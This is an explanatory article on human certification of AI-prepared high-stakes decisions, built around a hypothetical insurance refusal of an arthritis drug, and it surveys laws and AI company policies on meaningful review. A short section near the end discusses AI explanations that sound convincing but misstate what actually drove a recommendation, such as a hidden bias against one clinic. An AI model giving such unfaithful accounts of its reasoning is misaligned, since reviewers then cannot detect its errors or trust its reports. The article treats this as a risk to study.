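# Expert Certification of AI Decision Explanations: Workload, Reviewer Reliability and Rubber-Stamping

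## What an expert certifies, and why anyone requires it

Expert certification is a safeguard for decisions that an AI system prepares and a person approves. For each case, the system produces a recommendation and an explanation, which is the reasons given to people for that recommendation. Before the decision takes effect, a qualified reviewer checks the explanation and certifies, usually with a signature, that it supports the decision.

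Expert certification is meant for high-stakes cases, where the outcome can seriously affect a person's health, legal rights, money, work, housing or access to services. Organisations already automate many such decisions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval as examples.

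### A refused drug

US health insurers often decide whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. This procedure, called prior authorization, typically applies to expensive drugs, advanced scans and elective surgery, according to NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Insurers have adopted AI for it quickly. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization. The tools on sale to insurers often determine whether a patient meets the requirements and write the recommendation and the letters.

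The following case is hypothetical, though each of its steps has a counterpart in real insurance practice. A woman has rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Her doctor orders a biologic, an expensive injected drug that suppresses part of the immune response. The insurer's policy sets two conditions. The patient must first have taken methotrexate, an older and cheaper drug, for at least 12 weeks, unless she could not tolerate it. She must also have a negative tuberculosis test or have started treatment for the infection, because the biologic can reactivate dormant tuberculosis. The insurer's AI system processes the request and recommends refusal, with this explanation:

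> The policy requires at least 12 weeks of methotrexate before a biologic. The patient took methotrexate for 6 weeks (patient record, page 14).

A sample tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates what happens before such a paragraph appears. According to Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, the tool verifies the doctor's registration and the diagnosis codes, looks up the coverage policy, extracts clinical facts from the documents and compares them with the policy's criteria. It then recommends approval, denial or "pend", which holds the request until more documents arrive. Under the default rules, an unmet criterion leads to denial and insufficient evidence to a pend. In the next stage, the recommendation can be confirmed or overridden, and the tool produces the letter. Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* describes the tool's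 initial checks as ones for a human reviewer to verify.

Refusals usually need further attention, though approvals may not. EviCore, which reviews requests for more than 100 insurers, uses an algorithm that can approve a request automatically but cannot refuse one, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported. Doubtful requests go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue the final denial. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe a similar division of labour at the insurer Cigna. They explain that many states want a doctor to make the final decision because denials have such serious consequences for patients.

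The arthritis file reaches a medical director, a physician the insurer employs to approve or reject requests. The director has the recommendation, the explanation, the patient's record and the policy, and can sign the refusal, approve the drug or ask for more documents. The Arizona Legislature's *20-3407. Denial of prior authorization; review of prior authorization*, in force since July 2026, requires the director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

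If the director signs, the insurer sends a letter giving the reasons, the relevant policy and the patient's appeal rights. The patient or her doctor can then ask the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer still refuses, people with private coverage can appeal to an independent reviewer (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026). In Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans within the federal programme for older and disabled Americans, the case goes to an independent reviewer automatically.

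KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that only 11.5% of denials that year were appealed. For most refused patients, then, the medical director is probably the last expert to look at the file. Of the appeals, 80.7% succeeded in part or in full. But appealed cases are self-selected, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that a successful appeal may only mean that the first request lacked a required document. The 80.7% figure therefore shouldn't be read as an error rate for medical directors' signatures.

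### The decision, the explanation and the system

The medical director's signature could vouch for the decision that, on this record and under this policy, the insurer should not pay for the drug. A doctor can give that assurance by working through the record and the policy, without reading the AI system's explanation. This is a professional judgement, and competent people may differ over it. When ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about a heart catheterization that EviCore had refused to a 61-year-old man in Ohio, three considered the procedure appropriate and one would not have recommended it.

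The director could also be signing to vouch for the explanation, which is certification in the strict sense. The signature would then mean that the patient took methotrexate for six weeks, that the policy requires 12, and that these facts justify the refusal.

Finally, a signature on one case does not show that the AI system as a whole is reliable, though a patient or a regulator might read it that way. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), separates outcome-based explanations of a particular decision from process-based explanations of how an organisation designed and governs its system. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between individual explanations of one output and global explanations of a model's overall behaviour. The medical director has an individual explanation.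 To learn how often the system misreads records, someone has to test it on many requests. KFF notes that California law requires a periodic assessment of the AI tool itself.

In a single case, the decision can also be right while the explanation is wrong, or the reverse. The table shows four versions of the arthritis patient's record, all with the same AI recommendation and explanation.

| What the full record contains | Explanation | Refusal under the policy |
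|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of methotrexate, no sign of intolerance, negative tuberculosis test | Correct | Right |
| 14 weeks of methotrexate, untreated tuberculosis infection | Wrong | Right |
| 6 weeks of methotrexate, stopped because of liver damage, negative tuberculosis test | Correct, but omits the exception | Wrong |
| 14 weeks of methotrexate, negative tuberculosis test | Wrong | Wrong |

Suppose the patient took methotrexate for 14 weeks and has an untreated infection. The insurer is right to refuse, but its letter gives the wrong reason. Her doctor collects pharmacy records and proves the 14 weeks on appeal. The insurer then objects because of the infection, which the letter didn't mention. The ICO observes that people use the reasons for a decision to contest it or to change what they can about their situation, and this patient can do neither. A director could sign the refusal if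 vouching only for the decision, but not if certifying the explanation.

Now suppose that she stopped after six weeks because the drug was damaging her liver. Both sentences of the explanation are still true, but the refusal is wrong because the policy makes an exception for patients who cannot tolerate methotrexate. The director would find the error only by reading parts of the record and the policy that the explanation does not cite. Certification therefore covers both whether the explanation is true and whether it supports the decision.

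An explanation may be true, and sufficient to justify the refusal, without reporting what led the system to recommend it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) notes that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's underlying decision process.

### Forms of explanation

The arthritis explanation is a short text with a page reference. AI systems can present their reasons in several other forms, and the form affects what information a reviewer has.

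- Highlighted inputs: the display marks the words in the file that counted most towards the output, such as "methotrexate" and "6 weeks". Software calculates an importance score for each word. As Sun explains, one method is to delete or mask a word and measure how far the output changes. The reviewer learns which words mattered but has to infer why.
- Extracted passages: the system selects whole fragments of the file, for instance the pharmacy entry on page 14. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) gives two of the usual criteria for a good extract. It should be enough, on its own, to classify the case correctly, and it should be sparse but made up of consecutive text instead of single words.
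- Written rationale: the system gives its reasons in ordinary sentences, which can use words that do not occur in the file. A model may compose them after it has already reached its answer.
- Step-by-step reasoning: the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. Here it might note that the policy requires 12 weeks, that the first prescription began on 3 March, that the last one ran out on 14 April, and that the interval is six weeks.
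- Cited evidence: the explanation points to a page of the record, a clause of the policy or a medical guideline, so that the reviewer can look it up.

Developers can combine these forms. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares several kinds of explanation, and one of its prompts tells the model to reason step by step before answering and to cite evidence from the supplied text as it goes. The explanations are also very short. For one model, explanations built from highlighted words averaged 10 words, after-the-fact explanations 26 and step-by-step rationales 31. A patient's file can run to many pages, so a reviewer who relies on an explanation this short is relying on what the system selected from the file.

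### Older practices

Certification borrows from checks that are much older than AI. In some breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, sometimes without the second seeing the first one's opinion. In hospitals, senior doctors countersign trainees' notes or orders and take on some responsibility for them.

Insurers had a similar process, in which a nurse recommended a denial and a doctor decided. Rucker and Armstrong describe Debby Day, a medical director who had worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years and who researched guidelines and patients' records before signing. While reviewing a request for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation, Day noticed that a nurse had entered the mother as the patient. She corrected the file, preventing an almost certain denial. Supporters of certification want experts to catch errors like this.

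The medical director in the arthritis case starts from a finished recommendation with reasons attached, whereas a radiologist giving an independent second reading starts from the images. Starting from a recommendation leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A director with this bias would read "6 weeks" and never open the pharmacy record. Mello and colleagues worry that AI-generated summaries may give medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it.

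### The argument in five premises

The case for requiring a signature starts with the fact that many coverage decisions call for an individual, sometimes clinical, review of the patient's circumstances. KFF warns that an algorithm used without human judgement may limit that review. Explanations seem to offer a way to restore that judgement. Nahar and colleagues write that explanations can make possible failures visible and so enable people to intervene before harm occurs. An expert who sees the system's reasons and must sign them should reject the bad ones, and if the expert fails to do so, the patient should have someone to hold to account. This argument rests on five premises.

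1. The explanation contains something that a reviewer can check. In the arthritis case, the medical director can compare the six weeks with the patient's record and the 12 weeks with the policy.
2. An expert who checks can tell a wrong explanation from a right one. The director would notice the missing eight weeks of methotrexate, or the exception for liver damage, and would still let a sound explanation through.
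3. Experts do check. The director opens the record and the policy before signing, including when the explanation reads well and the previous 50 were fine.
4. There is enough expert time. The insurer has enough qualified doctors for the number of refusals, and each doctor has enough minutes for each file.
5. The signature makes answerable someone who could have prevented the error. If a wrongful refusal harms the patient, there is a named doctor who had the information and the authority to stop it.

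The premises depend on one another. Time and diligence are of little use if the explanation contains nothing to check, and a skilled doctor who never opens the record will miss the same errors as an unskilled one. The fifth premise depends on all the others, because it is hard to justify blaming a medical director for an error they had no realistic chance of finding. It also requires that the director have real power to refuse. EDPS lists that power among the assumptions organisations make about human oversight, along with the belief that automation leaves human judgement unaffected.

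If an insurer asked its doctors to vouch only for the decision, it would not need the first premise, because they could work from the record and the policy alone. It would still need them to recognise a wrong refusal, look for one, have the time to do so, and be able to stop it.

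## What laws and AI companies count as meaningful review

Many rules require human review of automated decisions to be "meaningful", or use a similar word, to prevent organisations from adding a reviewer who has no real influence over the result. In practice the word stands for up to five conditions. The reviewer needs the competence to judge the case, the authority to change the outcome, access to the underlying evidence, and enough time to use it. Someone also has to keep a record of the review so that others can later tell whether it took place.

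Four of the five premises behind certification depend on these conditions. Access to evidence gives the reviewer something to check, competence lets them recognise an error, and time makes checking possible. Authority and a record make it fair to hold the reviewer to account. The remaining premise, that experts actually check, is hard to write into a rule, and lawmakers mostly address it only with adjectives such as "meaningful" and "independent".

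### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a human reviewer genuinely takes part in the decision, so organisations have a reason to overstate their reviewers' role.

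The article does not define genuine participation, but Europe's data protection authorities did in guidelines from 2018. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, an organisation's impact assessment, which analyses the risks of its data processing, should also record the degree of human involvement in the decision. That record describes the general procedure and does not cover how a reviewer handled a particular file.

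Under the EDPS's more demanding test, a decision is in effect automated if the person accepts the output mainly because an automated system produced it. A medical director could satisfy every condition in the 2018 guidelines on paper and still fail this test, which depends on why the director agreed. The test is also much harder for an outsider to apply.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown meaningful human review in its decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees in a specialist team had looked at the software's findings first, but it did not show what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and the court considered their intervention little more than symbolic. The ruling matters for certification because the court expected the company to prove that the review was real, and a signature alone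 would not have proved it.

Later in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank made the final decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Having a person at the end of the process therefore does not help if an earlier automated step has already determined the result. Colorado addresses the same problem in the rules it adopted in November 2026 for its law SB26-189, which presume that a score mattered if the decision-maker saw it. A company that claims its employee saw the score but ignored it has to overcome that presumption.

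The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not list competence, authority or evidence as conditions for meaningful involvement, but the government can add detail through regulations.

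The new UK law also permits more solely automated decisions than the old one. Organisations must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a UK insurer processing the arthritis patient's file would have less freedom than a shop deciding whether to offer credit. Human intervention under these safeguards can come after the decision and only if the person asks for it, whereas certification has to come before the decision takes effect and also protects people who never complain.

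### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

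"Support" could reasonably include enough time and access to the file, but the Act does not specify either. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs record what the system did but may contain nothing about what the reviewer read or thought.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision from the AI governance company Holistic AI, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III includes employment, education and credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus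 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. It also covers eligibility for public healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but it does not mention a private insurer's refusal to pay for a drug.

The amendment also weakened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. Lawmakers made the change partly because they considered the old duty too burdensome for smaller companies. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

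Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a system from Annex III and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers (agentliability-eu.pages.dev), notes that this right also covers decisions with a human in the loop, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR is limited to solely automated ones. But Article 86 does not require a qualified person to check the explanation before the deployer sends it.

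The right in Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it has applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. Article 13, which requires developers to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output, is also postponed. Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

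The Act's most specific review procedure is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify those people. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. A false match could do great harm in these areas. The section "Review procedures that have been tried" discusses whether a second reviewer catches many errors.

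### Insurance, privacy and medical software in the US

US insurance rules focus on refusals. In California, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, the state law SB 1120 has made clear that an AI tool cannot make this decision instead. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

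California also requires insurers to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, and to give patients a clear explanation of the reasons, including the clinical ones. A named person and a written explanation are two parts of certification, but the law does not expressly require that person to have checked the explanation.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another appropriate professional with relevant expertise to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Coverage decisions must take account of the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Arizona's law, described above, also forbids the medical director from relying solely on someone else's recommendation. None of these rules guarantees the reviewer a minimum amount of time. The existing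 time limits are deadlines that protect patients from delay. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have generally had seven days to decide a standard prior authorization request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. An insurer with too few doctors must therefore speed up reviews to avoid missing these deadlines, and the rules may allow that.

California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. Its regulations cover automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A human is sufficiently involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

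The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a federal statute exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

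This test comes closer than the other rules to requiring an explanation that someone can check. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which data it was developed on and how well it performed in validation. The software should also show the relevant patient information and point out what is missing. The FDA also reasoned that a professional dealing with an emergency is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation independently.

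A product can pass the test if clinicians could review the basis for a recommendation, even if those who use it never do. The test also concerns software for diagnosis and treatment, so it does not apply when an insurer's medical director decides what to pay for.

### Anthropic's current policy

AI companies set their own conditions in usage policies and can suspend customers that break them. These private rules do not give a refused patient a right to appeal, but they can apply in places and sectors where the law requires no review.

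Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" every high-risk recommendation before anyone passes it on as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and enough training or experience in the field to judge it. Reviewers need a licence only where the law requires one for the underlying activity. They remain responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what is delivered or decided. The person affected must be told clearly that AI was used, though the customer does not have to name Claude.

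The requirements cover recommendations in eleven areas:

1. Legal: advice on someone's rights, obligations or specific legal matter, and documents for them to sign or file.
2. Medical: diagnosis, treatment, medication and the interpretation of symptoms or test results, including in mental health.
3. Finance: personalised advice on specific investments or on someone's own taxes.
4. Credit: approving, refusing or setting the terms of a loan, and the credit scores used for this.
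5. Insurance: pricing, claims, cancellations, and decisions on coverage, prior authorization or medical necessity.
6. Housing: rental and purchase applications, evictions and foreclosures.
7. Employment: hiring, promotion, pay, shifts, performance evaluation and dismissal.
8. Education and credentials: admissions, decisive exams other than multiple-choice tests, professional licences and misconduct cases.
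9. Healthcare access: priority on waiting lists, and eligibility for a treatment or care programme.
10. Public benefits and services: eligibility, amounts, suspension and termination.
11. Legal status and adjudication: the outcome of civil, administrative or arbitration cases, and immigration, asylum or citizenship status.

The list omits criminal justice because Anthropic bans using its models to make or suggest decisions there, even with a reviewer. The policy sets separate requirements for models that control physical equipment.

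The refusal of the arthritis drug clearly falls under insurance. The medical director would have to review it, and a doctor would easily qualify under the definition. An experienced nurse without a medical degree could also qualify, unless the law reserves the decision for doctors, as several US insurance rules do. In areas without licensing, such as hiring, the customer has to judge who has enough experience.

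Several exclusions narrow the requirements. They exempt general information that does not apply to an individual's circumstances, wellness content, and business operations that do not concern a specific individual. They also exempt carrying out a decision that a person has already made, and applying a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgement about the individual. In the arthritis case, comparing six weeks with the required 12 might count as applying a fixed rule. Deciding whether the patient could not tolerate methotrexate is harder to describe that way, and the requirements list prior authorization by name, so an insurer that relied on this exclusion would be taking a risk.

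Two other exclusions affect explanations. Customers do not need a review for internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. A model can therefore condense a 40-page record for the medical director without anyone first checking the summary against the record. Customers also do not need a review when a model helps someone understand a decision they have already received from a qualified person, as long as the model makes no new high-risk recommendation. If the patient later asks a chatbot why the insurer refused her drug, the policy allows an answer that no expert has seen. That answer could be wrong even if the medical director reviewed the original refusal carefully.

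### Favourable decisions without a reviewer

Where the law permits, Anthropic waives human review for some customer decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual. The waiver covers paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions do not qualify. The waiver does not cover loans, jobs or housing, so a bank still needs a qualified person to review a loan approval, even if the applicant is getting exactly the terms they wanted.

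The main argument for the waiver is that it saves expert time for cases where an error would hurt the person affected. A patient who gets the drug they asked for is unlikely to need a doctor's signature to protect them from the insurer. EviCore's approve-only algorithm follows the same logic. The waiver also gives organisations a mild incentive to approve, because an approval takes less work to process than a refusal.

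But a favourable decision can still do harm. Suppose the arthritis patient has taken methotrexate for 14 weeks and has an untreated tuberculosis infection. If the system overlooks the infection and approves the biologic, the decision is wholly favourable in Anthropic's sense, yet the drug could reactivate the tuberculosis. The waiver for coverage applies only to care that a clinician has ordered, so her own doctor should have checked for tuberculosis. But the insurer's reviewer is no longer there as a second safeguard. Wrongly approving benefits can also do harm, because the agency may have less money for eligible people or may later demand repayment from those it paid by mistake.

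### Earlier versions of the policy

Anthropic's rules on review have changed considerably since 2023. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited automated decisions about people's creditworthiness, employment and housing. It also required businesses to have a qualified professional in the field review legal, medical or financial advice before giving it to consumers.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced the bans on automated lending, employment and housing decisions with a requirement for professional review, and extended that requirement to seven categories, including insurance. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a decision that a professional has properly reviewed is arguably no longer automated. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk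 Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* reproduces the clause in force before November 2026, which still called for "a qualified professional in that field".

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications. For reviewers, some go further than that:

| | June 2024 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Qualified professional in the field | Person with relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one |
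| Standard | "Review" | "Meaningfully review" |
| Power to change the output | Not mentioned | Required |
| Responsible for accuracy | The business | The qualified person |
| Favourable decisions | No exemption | Exempt in four situations |
| Scope | Seven broad categories | Eleven defined areas |

The new text requires a more demanding review and is more flexible about who may carry it out. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the list no longer includes automatically published media content, one of the seven older categories. It also reports that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation and can now act on suspicion, with responses that range from a warning to termination.

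The most important change for certification is probably that earlier versions of Anthropic's usage policy held the business responsible for accuracy, while the current one names the individual reviewer. This fits the idea that a signature should make somebody answerable, but it could also shift blame from the insurer that sets a doctor's caseload to the doctor. The policy gives the reviewer authority over the output but no right to more time or fewer files. A usage policy also cannot make a doctor legally liable by itself, so courts may still hold the insurer liable.

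### OpenAI and Google

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Such actions include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI gives twelve example areas, including insurance, medicine, employment and credit. A copy of the policies from November 2025 has "decisions" instead of "actions". The broader word suits AI agents, which can submit a form or transfer money without making what looks like a formal decision.

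OpenAI does not define human review in this clause, and it sets no requirements for the reviewer's qualifications or authority, or for evidence. Under a separate, stricter rule, anyone who offers an AI tool that gives tailored advice of a kind requiring a licence must have "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The professional need not check each answer. A law firm might argue that a lawyer who designed and tested its chatbot was appropriately involved, even if no lawyer read the chatbot's advice to a particular client.

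Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk domains if they lack human supervision. Google does not explain what supervision involves, so the word could describe a doctor who reads every refusal or a manager who looks at monthly statistics.

The three companies also differ on favourable decisions. Suppose an insurer wants to approve drug requests automatically. Anthropic permits this if a clinician ordered the drug and the approval is complete. Google's prohibition covers only detrimental decisions, so it would not normally apply. OpenAI has no exemption for favourable decisions, and an approval materially affects a patient's access to care, so its policy, read literally, requires a person to review the approval. The insurer could therefore need different procedures for different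 companies' models, unless OpenAI grants it an exception.

### Which conditions each instrument sets

The table compares the main laws and policies. A dash means the instrument sets no express condition of that kind. The table has no column for review time because none of these instruments sets a minimum. The FDA's 2022 guidance comes closest, in its remarks about emergencies.

| Instrument | Competence | Authority to change the outcome | Evidence | Record of the review | What the person reviews |
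|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Yes | Yes | All relevant data | General level of human involvement | Decision |
| UK law since February 2026 | – | – | – | – | Decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, with training | Yes | Means to interpret the output | System logs | System's output |
| AI Act, biometric identification | Yes, two people | Yes | Means to interpret the output | Identity of both reviewers | Match |
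| California insurance law | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Yes | Medical history, circumstances and doctor's recommendation | Name of the responsible professional | Decision |
| Medicare Advantage | Relevant medical expertise | – | Medical history, notes and doctor's recommendation | – | Decision |
| California privacy regulations | Able to interpret the output | Yes | Output and other relevant information | – | Output and decision |
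| FDA test for exempt software | Health professional | – | Basis for the recommendation | – | Recommendation and its basis |
| Anthropic | Training or experience, licence where required | Yes | – | – | Recommendation |
| OpenAI, high-stakes actions | – | – | – | – | Action |
| Google | – | – | – | – | Decision |

Competence is the most common requirement. An organisation can easily demonstrate competence with a diploma and authority with a job description. A record of the review is the least common requirement, although an outsider would need one to find out whether the review was genuine.

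The last column matters most for certification. These rules generally require a person to review a decision or an output, but not to confirm that the accompanying explanation is correct. The FDA's test depends on clinicians having access to the basis for a recommendation, but no clinician has to vouch for that basis. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of "what is delivered", which seems to include any reasons delivered with the advice. Under other rules, an insurer could satisfy the review requirement with a doctor who worked only from the medical record and ignored the system's explanation. If the insurer then copied that explanation into its letter, the patient might receive a reason that no expert had endorsed.

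### Thirty seconds, or only a summary

A medical director may be a qualified rheumatologist with full authority to approve the drug, but have only thirty seconds for each file. In that time, the director can read the explanation and perhaps open page 14 to confirm the six weeks of methotrexate, but can't search a long record for the reason the treatment stopped. If the patient stopped because of liver damage, the director will probably miss the exception and sign a wrongful refusal.

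This director satisfies every express condition on competence and authority. The review would probably also satisfy OpenAI's and Google's wording, since a human did look at the case. It should fail under the GDPR guidelines, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in a long file in thirty seconds. It should also fail under California's insurance law if the director did not consider the patient's medical history. Anthropic's word "meaningfully" also suggests that the review should fail, but the policy gives customers no standard for judging whether thirty seconds is too short. The insurers' doctors accused of signing refusals in bulk, discussed in "Approval without checking", were in a similar position.

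Lawmakers could set a minimum review time, but a single minimum would not suit every case. Thirty seconds may be plenty for a request that lacks a required test result, and an hour may be too little for a complicated cancer case. Reviewers could also leave a file open while doing something else. A record of which documents the director opened, and for how long, would be more useful, especially if a court expects the company to prove that the review was real, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. That record would still be only indirect evidence of what the director understood.

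Another director might have an hour to review the same file but see only an AI-written summary of it. The summary correctly reports six weeks of methotrexate and a negative tuberculosis test but omits the liver damage. The director can reread the summary and consult the policy, and may even wonder why the treatment ended so early, but cannot find out without the record.

This review should fail under the GDPR guidelines, the California rules and the Medicare Advantage rules, which all require access to the case itself. The AI Act is less clear. A deployer could argue that the director is competent, trained and able to reverse the output, and the director's lack of access to the record would count against the deployer only if "necessary support" includes that access. Anthropic's policy has the same gap, because the director is qualified, has authority and takes the task seriously, and the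 policy does not require anyone to check the summary itself.

Doctors have long relied on summaries, including those that nurses prepare, and requiring every reviewer to read every page would make many reviews impractical. But a doctor who doubts a nurse's summary can usually open the record or ask the nurse. The director with only the AI's summary can do neither, so their one safe option is to refuse to sign until someone supplies the record. A rule that gives them authority over the outcome but no access to the evidence doesn't back that demand.

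## Correct, faithful and plausible explanations

The first premise of certification is that the explanation contains something a reviewer can check. Whether it does depends on which of four properties the reviewer must vouch for.

- Correct: the explanation's factual and professional claims are true of the case.
- Faithful: it reports what actually moved the system to its recommendation.
- Sufficient: its reasons, if true, would justify the decision without any further facts.
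- Plausible: a competent reader finds it convincing.

By this definition, the explanation for refusing the arthritis drug is not quite sufficient. A sufficient version would add that the record shows no sign of intolerance.

Each property can occur without the other three. Suppose the patient took methotrexate for six weeks, tolerated it well and tested negative for tuberculosis, and her doctor put the negative test on the request form. The refusal is right, and the table shows four explanations the system might give for it, each with only one of the properties.

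| Explanation | What moved the system | Only property |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient has rheumatoid arthritis." | Six weeks of methotrexate | Correct |
| "The patient has declined this drug (page 9)." | Misreading a note that she declined a flu vaccine | Faithful |
| "The patient has an untreated tuberculosis infection." | Six weeks of methotrexate | Sufficient |
| "Her arthritis is mild, and doctors usually reserve biologics for severe disease." | Six weeks of methotrexate | Plausible |

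The diagnosis is true but is no reason to refuse. The claim that she declined the drug is false, and odd since her doctor has just ordered it, but it does match the system's mistake. An untreated infection would justify the refusal, but the medical director can see the negative test on the form. The remark about mild disease sounds like something a rheumatologist would write, but her record shows severe joint damage, and severity isn't in the policy.

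Explanations usually have several of these properties at once, and the hardest combination to detect is correct, sufficient and plausible but unfaithful. For example, the system may have learned from old decisions that the insurer usually refused requests from a certain clinic. It recommends refusal for that reason, then produces a paragraph about the six weeks. This patient loses nothing, because the policy supports the refusal anyway. But the system will also be more likely to recommend refusal for the clinic's next patient, who may have taken methotrexate for 14 weeks.

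A faithful explanation can be useful even when it is wrong. If the system misread 14 weeks as six and the explanation gives six, a director who checks the pharmacy record will find the error that caused the refusal.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Correctness is no substitute for faithfulness either, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes for medical reasoning.

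Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this tool, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its output.

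### Measuring faithfulness on the model

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the input and observing what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations that consist of passages extracted from a text. In both, *p* is the probability that the model assigns to its original recommendation:

*sufficiency* = *p*(full file) − *p*(cited passages only)

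*comprehensiveness* = *p*(full file) − *p*(file without the cited passages)

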